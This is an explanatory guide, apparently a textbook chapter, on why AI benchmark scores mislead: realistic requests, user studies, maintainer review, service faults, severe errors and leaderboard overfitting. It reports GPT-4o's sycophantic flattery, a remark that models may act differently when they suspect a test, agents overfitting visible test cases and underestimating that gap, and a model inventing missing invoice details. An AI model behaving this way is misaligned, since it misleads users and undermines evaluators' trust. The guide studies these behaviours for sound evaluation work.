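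The diagnosis "misreads word problems" is still too broad to act on. Rereading the failed replies, the tester notices that many of the stories mention a number irrelevant to the answer, such as how many lorries brought the crates. The tester then gives the model 50 new stories, each in three versions: one with an irrelevant number, one without it, and one with an irrelevant sentence of the same length but no number. The third version is included because a longer story might be harder even without an extra number. The model gets 27 of the 50 wrong with the irrelevant number, 4 without it, and 5 with the irrelevant sentence that has no number.

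The tester can now report that the model, asked in English and without tools, fails 27 of 50 word problems that contain an irrelevant number and 4 of the same 50 when that number is removed. A developer can add training problems with irrelevant details, and a company that gives the model long invoices full of unrelated figures knows to test those first.

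## Comparing test conditions with real use

The company with the long invoices now knows which weakness to look for, but not how much trouble it will cause. Each of the tester's 50 problems had a clear question, every number the model needed and one stored answer. An employee is more likely to forward an invoice with the words "can you check this?", skim the reply and pay the bill. Models often do worse in such conditions than on a benchmark, though sometimes they do better.

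Before relying on a benchmark result, a tester can compare the test with the intended use on six points:

| | In a typical benchmark | In use |
|---|---|---|
| **Request** | Complete and carefully written | Short, often with something missing |
| **User** | None, since software sends the whole question | Someone who decides what to tell the model and what to believe |
| **Standard** | A stored answer or automatic tests | Whether someone accepts the work |
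| **Behaviour** | Whatever the designers thought to test | Everything the model does |
| **Service** | One fixed setup | Many servers, with settings that change |
| **Errors** | Usually all count the same | Some cost far more than others |

### Requests that leave things out

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with 718 requests that programmers typed to coding agents. Each request is the first message of a session from a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions.

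Users only described the problem in 88% of the real requests, sometimes with a minor extra such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark problems gave so little information. The other benchmark problems included details such as the steps that trigger a bug, the software version or the result the user expected.

To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues made sparse versions of 381 benchmark tasks. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each problem statement by type of information and rewrote them in a casual style. The researchers then left out most types, in the proportions they had seen in real requests. The hidden tests stayed the same, so unlike a perturbed variant, a sparse version has the same solution as the original. Seven models attempted both versions three times in the same harness:

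| Model | Original requests | Sparse requests | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 4.0 |

Every model solved fewer tasks when given realistic requests, by 6.4 points on average. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, but its lead over Qwen3.7 Plus is only half a point, and scores typically varied by about a point from run to run. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points between the two models, but the shift calculated from the scores in the table is 1.5 points. It's safer to call the models tied. MiMo V2.5 Pro cost 6.5 cents per task and Qwen3.7 Plus cost 16.1 cents. A buyer who trusted the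 original order would have paid about two and a half times as much for a model that was no better on realistic requests.

The researchers then tested four of the models, removing one type of information at a time. Removing minor extras, software details and steps to reproduce the bug from bug reports lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total. Also removing the description of what the program should have done lowered them by another 8.0. In requests for new features, removing the reason for wanting the feature lowered scores by 3.4 points on average. Casual wording made no significant difference when the information stayed the same.

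These models therefore fix fewer bugs when the user doesn't describe the correct behavior. A developer may be able to solve this without a model that programs better, because the coding tool could ask the user, as Kim and colleagues suggest. The test didn't let the models ask questions.

Part of the drop may also come from the scoring. If a user writes only that an export loses empty rows, several repairs may be reasonable, but the hidden tests accept only the one described in the original report, even though a real user might be happy with another. The study also left out the strongest models available at the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at guessing what people want.

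### The person between the model and the answer

In a conversation, the user also decides what to tell the model and which parts of the answer to believe. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with 1,298 UK adults.

Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant read one or two scenarios as if they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it.

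The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots, which ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+ respectively. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which a language model played the patient:

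| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models with simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Models with real participants | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

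In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, far less often than when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants then had to choose among them, and 39% of the conditions they listed were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked at random.

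The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

A tester could not have predicted these results from exam scores. The researchers picked 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of participants using it got the matching scenario right. A developer who blamed missing medical knowledge would have trained the model on material it could already handle. The model needed training to ask about symptoms that people leave out and to make its main recommendation hard to miss.

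Simulated patients cost much less than real ones but were a poor substitute. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one, while real people's choices varied. For naming conditions, the simulated results were unrelated to the real ones.

The measured gap between models working alone and people using models may be somewhat too large. A response counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, which favours responses that name more conditions, and participants named only 1.3 on average. The comparison between participants who used a model and the control group is fairer because both groups answered in the same way. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were not actually ill, and a frightened patient might do better or worse.

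### Work that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Automated tests check whether a program works. A software project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project.

*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares passing a benchmark's tests with being accepted into a real project. Four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. GPT-5 and four Claude models had written them for three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

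The reviewers also assessed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68%. Reviewers are inconsistent and their standards change over time, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with an approval rate of 34% therefore gets 50% on the adjusted scale.

On that scale, the models' pass rates on the automatic tests averaged 24 points above their approval rates (standard error 2.7 points). Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the human baseline, the gap would have been 35 points, and a tester would have attributed about 11 points to the models that probably came from the reviewing itself.

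The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't solve the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. These reasons separate models better than the approval rates do. Claude Opus 4 got barely more approvals than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 was rejected only for poor code, which a maintainer can probably tidy up. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

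OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found that the automatic tests could also be too strict. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they would have accepted a change for only one problem. Both findings can be right, because a faulty test lowers a model's score only when its work is otherwise correct. The sample of 27 problems is also small.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, so METR doesn't conclude that the models are unable to write acceptable code. Better instructions might remove many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

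### Behaviour that nobody tested

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had checked beforehand:

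- **Test sets:** the results generally looked good, including on tests of behaviour.
- **A/B test:** a small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it.
- **Safety evaluations:** these mostly looked for harm that a malicious user could cause.
- **Expert testers:** some of the staff who chatted with the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

OpenAI's release process had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good test results, released the update, and later admitted that this was wrong.

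The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem because it used signals such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences between two replies. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which OpenAI believes made the model more agreeable. A model that learns to please people will do well on these signals, so a trial with real users needs at least one measure that the training did not use.

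Vague doubts like those of the expert testers are a good source of new tests. For example, a tester could send the model the same business plan twice, presented once as the user's idea and once as a competitor's, and compare the verdicts. Forty such pairs would probably be enough to reveal a strong tendency to flatter.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, so good behaviour on a suite doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in use.

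### Faults in the running service

Benchmark testers choose a setup and keep it fixed. Users get whatever the company's servers are running that day. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025:

- The system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour.
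- A wrong setting occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so an English reply might contain Thai characters.
- A fault in the software that prepares models for Google's chips sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration.

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. Its evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

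A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why a benchmark could miss the first fault. Suppose a suite has 500 items, the healthy model scores 60%, and misrouted requests succeed 20 percentage points less often. Misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the score by 0.16 points, and misrouting 16% lowers it by 3.2 points. The standard error of one score is 2.2 points, so either drop could be sampling noise.

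The average also doesn't show how unevenly the fault affected users. Once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to handle the follow-up messages too, so some users had a bad session while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three more problems, all in the products around the model. The API, through which other software calls the model directly, was unaffected, so benchmarks run through it would have missed them.

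In March, the first change lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium. Anthropic's tests had predicted slightly worse answers and much shorter waits for most tasks. That prediction may well have been accurate, but it didn't show which side of the trade-off users would prefer. Users said they preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later.

A bug caused the second problem. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it kept deleting it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, as well as automated tests. Few benchmarks include a coding session that resumes after more than an hour, so a suite would be unlikely to trigger the bug.

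The third change was an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

After these incidents Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on a broad suite, and to have more staff use the public version of the tool. An outside tester can do something similar on a small scale by running the same 50 or 100 tasks through the real product every week and recording the date and version. This won't detect a fault in 1% of requests, but it should catch a large change in the default settings.

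### Errors that cost more than others

Most benchmarks give the same score, zero, to a slightly wrong answer and a disastrous one. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, measured the size of the errors instead, using a 2016 statistics competition. The competitors had to write one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets they couldn't see. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects.

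Perrett and colleagues gave the competition's instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 in 20 separate attempts. Eight of the resulting programs had errors about as small as those of the middling human teams. Four did worse, five produced extreme errors, and three didn't run.

The researchers measured the errors in standard deviations of the outcome, where an effect of 0.8 is considered large. The five extreme programs had typical errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion. Small mistakes in reasoning, such as weighting the data incorrectly, caused these errors. The human experts' typical errors differed by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

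If the eight good programs count as passes, the model scores 40%. A model whose other 12 programs only just missed the standard would get the same score but be much safer to use. Averaging the error sizes doesn't help, because the mean for the 17 programs that ran is about 19 billion, which is not close to the error of any one of them. Reporting how often the error exceeds a limit that matters to the user is more informative. Here, that happened 5 times in 20.

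Severe errors were common, but the study covers only one model and one task. A person who tried the programs on made-up data would have noticed an error of 112 billion, though perhaps not an error of 3. The human teams also had an advantage because they submitted finished work, while all 20 of the model's attempts counted.

Severe errors matter even when they are rare. Suppose a model that checks invoices gets 50 out of 1,000 wrong, and each mistake costs $20 to fix. A second model gets only 20 wrong, but two of those mistakes overpay a supplier by $5,000 each, while the other 18 cost $20 each. The second model is more accurate, at 98% against 95%, but its errors cost $10,360 in total, compared with $1,000 for the first.

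A small test will probably miss errors this rare. With two severe errors per 1,000 invoices, the chance of seeing even one in a random test of 100 is about 18%. As a rule of thumb, if a tester sees no severe errors in *n* tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, which is 3% after 100 tasks. The tester therefore has to search for severe errors deliberately, for example by separately testing the invoices where a mistake would be most expensive.

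### When a suite shows too little

Benchmarks can also understate what people can get from AI models. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Capability Frontier* that this happens because most benchmarks report one model's score on one attempt, while a user can choose between models and ask again. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks.

Their first comparison imagines an oracle, a selector that always sends a question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. If *μ<sub>nl</sub>* is the chance that model *l* answers question *n* correctly, the oracle's score over *N* questions is

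$$O = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{l}\,\mu_{nl}$$

Suppose one model has a 90% chance of answering a law question correctly and a 30% chance on a physics question, while another has 40% and 80%. Each averages 60%. An oracle that picks the better model for each question would send the law question to the first and the physics question to the second, and average 85%.

Across the 16 benchmarks, the best single model on each averaged 82.4% and the oracle 88.8%, so the average error rate fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of 36%. Fowler and colleagues report a 54% reduction because they average the 16 separate percentage reductions, and benchmarks with few errors left raise that average. On a C++ version of HumanEval, for instance, accuracy rose from 95.1% to 99.3%, which counts as an 86% reduction in errors.

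The second comparison adds repeated attempts and a judge that always recognises a correct answer. With up to ten attempts per model, average accuracy reaches 95.2%, a reported 82% reduction in errors. Under these conditions, a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, since 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> = 0.89.

Both scores are upper bounds on what a real system could achieve. The oracle already knows how well each model does on each question, while real routing software has to predict this from the question's wording and will sometimes be wrong. The judge in the second comparison makes no mistakes and costs nothing. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, the score reaches 100%, probably in part because repeated guessing eventually hits the right option. A user wouldn't know which guess was right. In the medical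 study, a relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of the conversations, but participants often failed to pick it out.

Asking every model ten times cost $9.34 per question on average, compared with 17 cents for the best single model. All the authors list an affiliation with the company Martian, and one of them co-wrote an earlier benchmark for routing systems.

The argument works best where users have a good way to check answers. A programmer with thorough tests can ask for ten versions of a function and keep one that passes. METR's maintainers would still have objected to many versions that pass, so even with good tests the upper bound is some way above what people would accept. The oracle has a narrower use for someone searching for weaknesses. If one model fails contract questions that another answers reliably, the first model has a weakness, but a company with access to both can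 easily use the second for those questions.

### Checking the suite against a sample of real tasks

The most direct way to find out whether a suite reflects real use is to compare it with a sample of the work itself:

1. **Draw the tasks at random** from real records, such as last month's requests. Staff who pick examples by hand tend to remember the odd ones. Get permission to use the messages and remove private details.
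2. **Keep each request as it arrived,** with its typing errors, attachments and missing information.
3. **Run the models through the product that people will use,** with its default settings.
4. **Ask the people who would receive the work to judge it,** without telling them which model produced it. Mix in some work by colleagues as a baseline. For each rejection, ask for the main reason and what the mistake would have cost.
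5. **Compare the ranking** of the models with their ranking on the suite.
6. **Compare the types of error.**

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the company with the invoices has two candidate models, C and D, and a suite of 500 questions about business documents. It draws 150 requests from its accounts department and adds 50 replies that its staff wrote.

| | Suite (500 questions) | Real requests that staff accepted |
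|---|---|---|
| Model C | 84% | 87 of 150 (58%) |
| Model D | 81% | 104 of 150 (69%) |
| Colleagues | not tested | 44 of 50 (88%) |

Model C leads on the suite, but model D leads on real requests. For 26 of the requests staff accepted only D's reply, and for 9 they accepted only C's. The paired formula gives a *z* of 2.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The colleagues' 88% is the realistic maximum.

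Ranking only two models is a weak test of the suite. A useless suite would put them in the right order half the time, so the company would have learned little if the two rankings had agreed. With five models, chance would produce the right order only once in 120 times, so including a few models that the company doesn't plan to buy would make the test stronger.

The types of error show what the suite is missing. These are the main faults in model C's failed answers:

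| Fault | Suite (80 failures) | Real requests (63 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Misread a figure | 46 | 11 |
| Slipped in the arithmetic | 27 | 3 |
| Made up a missing detail | 0 | 29 |
| Wrote a reply that was too long or unclear to use | 7 | 14 |
| Approved a payment that it should have stopped | 0 | 6 |

Every question in the suite contains all the information the model needs, so the suite could not show that C makes up missing details. Among the real requests, 52 left out something necessary, such as an exchange rate or an order number. C invented the missing detail in 29 of them and D in 8. Someone should review all six wrongly approved payments, because they probably cost more than the other 57 failures together.

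A sample from the records has its own bias. People stop asking for things that the old system did badly, so those tasks will be rare in the sample. A product that doesn't exist yet has no records. The tester can ask the staff which tasks they still do by hand and add some of those to the test.

Recorded requests also work poorly for long conversations. If model D asks a question that the original system never asked, the records don't contain the user's answer, and the medical study suggests that a simulated user won't supply a realistic one. For a chatbot, the company would need a small trial that randomly assigns real people to C, D or their usual way of working.

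Single requests are enough for the invoices. The company can buy model D, or it can ask C's developer to fix a weakness it can now describe. When a request about an invoice leaves out a necessary detail, C makes one up in 29 of 52 cases.

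## Keeping development decisions from overfitting to public benchmarks

Suppose model C's developer wants to stop it from making up missing details. The team changes the training data, trains a new version, runs its usual benchmarks and keeps the version if the scores go up. It repeats this for several months with different data, settings and lengths of training. The team never trains on test items, so a check for contamination or benchmark-specific tuning would find nothing. The scores can still end up too high, because the team has repeatedly chosen versions that were partly lucky on the same questions. This inflation is called adaptive overfitting.

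### How much the best of 20 versions owes to luck

In this invented example, a team trains 20 versions of a model and tests them on the same 500 questions. Each version would get 70% right on an unlimited supply of similar questions, but the standard error of a score on this test is about 2 points, so some versions score 68% and others 72%. The team keeps the version with the highest score.

The highest of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or 3.8 points here. The team therefore reports about 73.8% and believes it has gained almost 4 points, but the winner would score about 70% on new questions.

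| Versions tried | Average luck of the best one (500 items, true score 70%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points |

Most of the gain from luck comes from the first few versions, and going from 20 versions to 100 adds only 1.3 points. A test with 2,000 items would halve every number in the table.

The figures in the table apply to versions that make independent errors, but versions of the same model mostly fail the same items. If their errors have a correlation *ρ*, the luck is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it from 3.8 points to 1.9.

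Choosing the highest-scoring version is still sensible when the versions really differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and their errors are independent, the winner of 20 will score about 4.3 points above the average version but actually be about 0.8 points better. The team shouldn't report a 4.3-point improvement.

The same thing happens when a team tunes a prompt instead of a model. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran automatic prompt searches for 11 open models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro. When they scored the best prompt on the same items used to select it, the result was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

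Some of that difference is real quality, because the reference gives all the shortlisted prompts nearly equal weight and the best prompt may well be better than the average one. Another method in the same experiment gives a fairer measure of luck. It picked the winner on one half of the items, scored it on the other half, and averaged over ten random splits. Its estimates were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winners' scores on the items used to pick them. An error of that size is small for one choice, but developers make many in a row.

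### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a contestant can inflate a score without any skill on Kaggle, a site where teams compete to predict a dataset's hidden answers and can submit repeatedly. The contestant submits random answers to yes-or-no questions many times and keeps every submission that scores better than 50%. For the final submission, the contestant gives each question the answer that most of the kept submissions gave.

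Each kept submission is right slightly more often than chance on those questions, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions on 4,000 questions would give a final score of about 61%. The contestant would still get 50% on any other questions.

When a development team keeps every change that raised its benchmark score, some of those changes will have helped only on that benchmark's items. This is similar to keeping random guesses that happened to score well, though the team's changes aren't random.

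Blum and Hardt's defence is to tell contestants less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works like this:

1. Choose a margin *η*, such as 2 points, and start without a best score.
2. When a new model comes in, calculate its error on the hidden items.
3. If the error is lower than the best one so far by more than *η*, round it to the nearest multiple of *η* and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

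Suppose the best published score is 70%, and a new version must beat it by a margin of 2 points to change the leaderboard. If a version scores 71.5%, the leaderboard still shows 70%. The next version scores 72.6%, and the leaderboard moves to 72%. A third scores 73.9% and changes nothing, because it beats 72% by less than the margin.

This works because the top score on the leaderboard can't change very often. With a margin of 2 points, it can improve only about 50 times between the worst possible score and the best, however many models people submit. From every other submission, people learn only that the model was not clearly better.

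If developers submit *k* models and the test has *n* items, then with a suitable margin the published best score is, with high probability, no further from the true best than

$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

The *O* means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. A leaderboard that releases every score has no such protection. The attack can push its error to the order of

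$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

On a 4,000-item test, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the first expression by only about 1.1 and the second by 10.

The Ladder limits how luck builds up over many submissions, but luck can still affect a single choice. If the published best is 70% and the margin is 2 points, at least one of the 20 equally good versions from the earlier example would clear that margin by luck about 97% of the time. A 5-point margin would cut that to 14%, but it would also miss a real 3-point improvement about five times out of six.

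Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the paired difference between the new model and the current best. The margin is therefore small when the two models give nearly the same answers. On 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality, this version produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's, so contestants lost little from the added protection.

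They suggest that many researchers already follow something like the Ladder without knowing it. A researcher who reacts only when a new model scores well above the previous best ignores the small score fluctuations that would otherwise lead to overfitting.

### Why subscores make a benchmark wear out faster

The Ladder assumes that there is one best score to beat. A suite for language models has many, since a model that sets no overall record may still be the best at law or Spanish. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that report several criteria and let each user weight them differently. It proves that, in the worst case, the number of items needed for a trustworthy leaderboard grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it levels off at the order of √*k*, the number needed to accurately answer every question that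 developers might ask about the test.

They also attacked four real suites, using stored results. Instead of new models, they submitted random routers, which sent each question to one of two existing language models. After submitting thousands of routers, they built a final one by majority vote, much as in the Kaggle attack. In one version, the leaderboard published only new overall records. In the other, it also published the task scores of any router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task.

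| Averages over four suites | Only new overall records | Task scores too |
|---|---|---|
| Final router came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones | 49% of trials | 95% of trials |
| Gap between published and held-out best scores (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |

The final router never came first on the held-out items in any trial.

These attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions only to fool the leaderboard, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But the result still creates a difficulty for anyone searching for weaknesses, because that search needs subscores. A team can deal with this by studying subscores as closely as it likes on one set of items and deciding in advance which few numbers it will look at on another.

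### Private variants on Arena

The best-known dispute about choosing the best of many versions concerns Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) found that Arena let companies test several unreleased variants of a model at once under anonymous names, see the results privately, and publish only the best one. Researchers call this best-of-N selection.

In March 2025, just before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main Arena, or 43 including the site's leaderboard for image questions. Google had 10 on the main site between January and March. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

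To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200. With 20 variants, the best rating was about 50 points higher than with no private testing. A summary box in the same version of the paper still gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which can't be right if 20 variants give 50.

The researchers also tested this on the live Arena site by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different variants of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which made both models and competes on Arena. They disclose this and say that their experience there prompted the study.

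Arena replied that the two ratings of the identical model had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. It said the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also said that the same rules applied to everyone and that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for.

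Arena is right that the two ratings are compatible, but noise also gives best-of-N selection its advantage. After 1,000 evenly split votes, the standard error of a rating is about 11 points, so the highest-rated of 27 identical models would look about 22 points better than it is. With 3,000 votes each, the gain falls to about 13 points, roughly in line with Arena's figure. Even that could matter at the top of the leaderboard, where the ratings are close together.

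If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real, and Arena considers it good to help companies find their best model. New votes after the release separate the real gain from luck, because only the real gain lasts.

The second part of the dispute concerns data. Companies receive the questions that Arena's users put to their models, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the total. To see what such data is worth, the researchers trained a small Cohere model three times, with different shares of Arena conversations in a training set of fixed size. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test:

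| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the MMLU score didn't rise. The model had become much better at answering the kind of prompt that Arena users write without becoming more knowledgeable.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a machine judge and no human votes, so the result isn't evidence about the live site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that rankings on the two have a correlation of 98.6%. But that correlation comes from models trained in the usual ways, and a model trained specifically on Arena conversations could be an exception. The experiment shows that Arena data helps on Arena-like prompts, but not how many rating points a company would gain.

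Arena's April 2026 policy explicitly allows all companies to test several variants before a release. Arena still gives them the results privately. If a company releases a model tested this way, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Companies that publish a score shortly before the release must confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release.

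The new votes remove most of the score gain that comes from luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended going further by permanently publishing every variant's score and limiting each company to, say, three variants at a time. The policy does neither, so an outsider still can't tell whether a top-ranked model was the only candidate or the best of 27.

### Agents that test their own work

AI agents that repeatedly check their work against the same examples face the same overfitting problem as development teams. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an agent's apparent progress carries over to hidden cases. The benchmark, which the company Mercor published in November 2026, has 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. The agent gets some example cases to test against, but its final score comes from hidden cases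 that it can't see or query. For 21 of the tasks, the researchers could score the same work on both sets of cases with the same rule.

On average, the 14 models scored 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. The three strongest models would have scored 64 on the visible cases, compared with 48 on the hidden ones. When the researchers asked the models to predict both scores from the records of their own runs, the predicted gap was only 5.5 points.

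One task was to rebuild machine parts from drawings. Gemini 4 Argon's best attempt perfectly reproduced both example parts shown in the paper but scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on two hidden parts of the same kinds. In another task, GPT-6.1 Sol was supposed to speed up the software that runs small Python programs, but it sped up the practice programs instead.

Cole and colleagues gave agents one more hour on two of the tasks. They told some agents to test every change on the visible cases and keep the old version if nothing looked better. These agents held back more changes, but their hidden scores were no higher than those of agents given a neutral instruction.

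Overfitting to the examples explains only part of the gap. In two tasks, the hidden cases came from different machines or regions by design, and the visible scores were about 70 points too high. Without those two tasks, the average gap is 12 points. On five of the nine tasks where the visible and hidden cases came from the same source, the gap was at most about 3 points. So a team that expects its model to meet unfamiliar conditions needs held-out items that include those conditions, because scores on more items of the old kind would overstate how well the model will perform.

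The visible scores were still useful for choosing between attempts and between models. Cole and colleagues found that picking the best of eight attempts by visible score gave a hidden score 6.4 points higher than picking one at random, about half the gain from a perfect choice. The visible and hidden scores also ranked the 14 models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which had a 35-point gap between its visible and hidden scores and would have ranked fifth instead of eighth by visible score.

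### Do rankings survive?

Studies of ordinary competitions have found much less overfitting than the attacks suggest. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In each competition, contestants could check their progress on a public ranking as often as the rules allowed, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final order.

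Researchers found a similar result with ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that computer scientists had competed on for most of the 2010s. They collected new test photographs using the original method. Models scored lower on the new images, but most of the improvement from one model to the next remained.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out the critics' case against benchmarks, including the objection that test scores give a skewed picture of what models can do. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts the criticism but argues that benchmarks worked anyway, because they put models in the right order. One test of this used ImageNot, a dataset of messy web images that matches ImageNet in size but little else. When researchers trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the models ranked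 in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

The Ladder offers one explanation. Another is that competing models tend to fail the same items, so luck matters less, as in the example with correlated versions. Blum and Hardt saw this in the photo competition when they scored the best 50 submissions on different halves of the data and the scores rose and fell together.

The ImageNet models all learned from the same photographs, but nobody outside a company knows what data its language model was trained on. Hardt considers this a serious difference. A worse model may rank higher because its training data included more material close to the test. Hardt's remedy is to train every model briefly on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all of them are equally well prepared. This requires access to the models' weights or a service for further training, and it measures a slightly different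 model from the one that people will use.

Evidence is mixed on whether language-model rankings stay the same when a benchmark's questions or scoring change. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions of six benchmarks, and most models scored lower but their order stayed largely the same. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, giving no credit for leaked items changed the order of four base models. These results are consistent if rankings stay stable when all the models have had similar exposure to a test and change when one has had far more.

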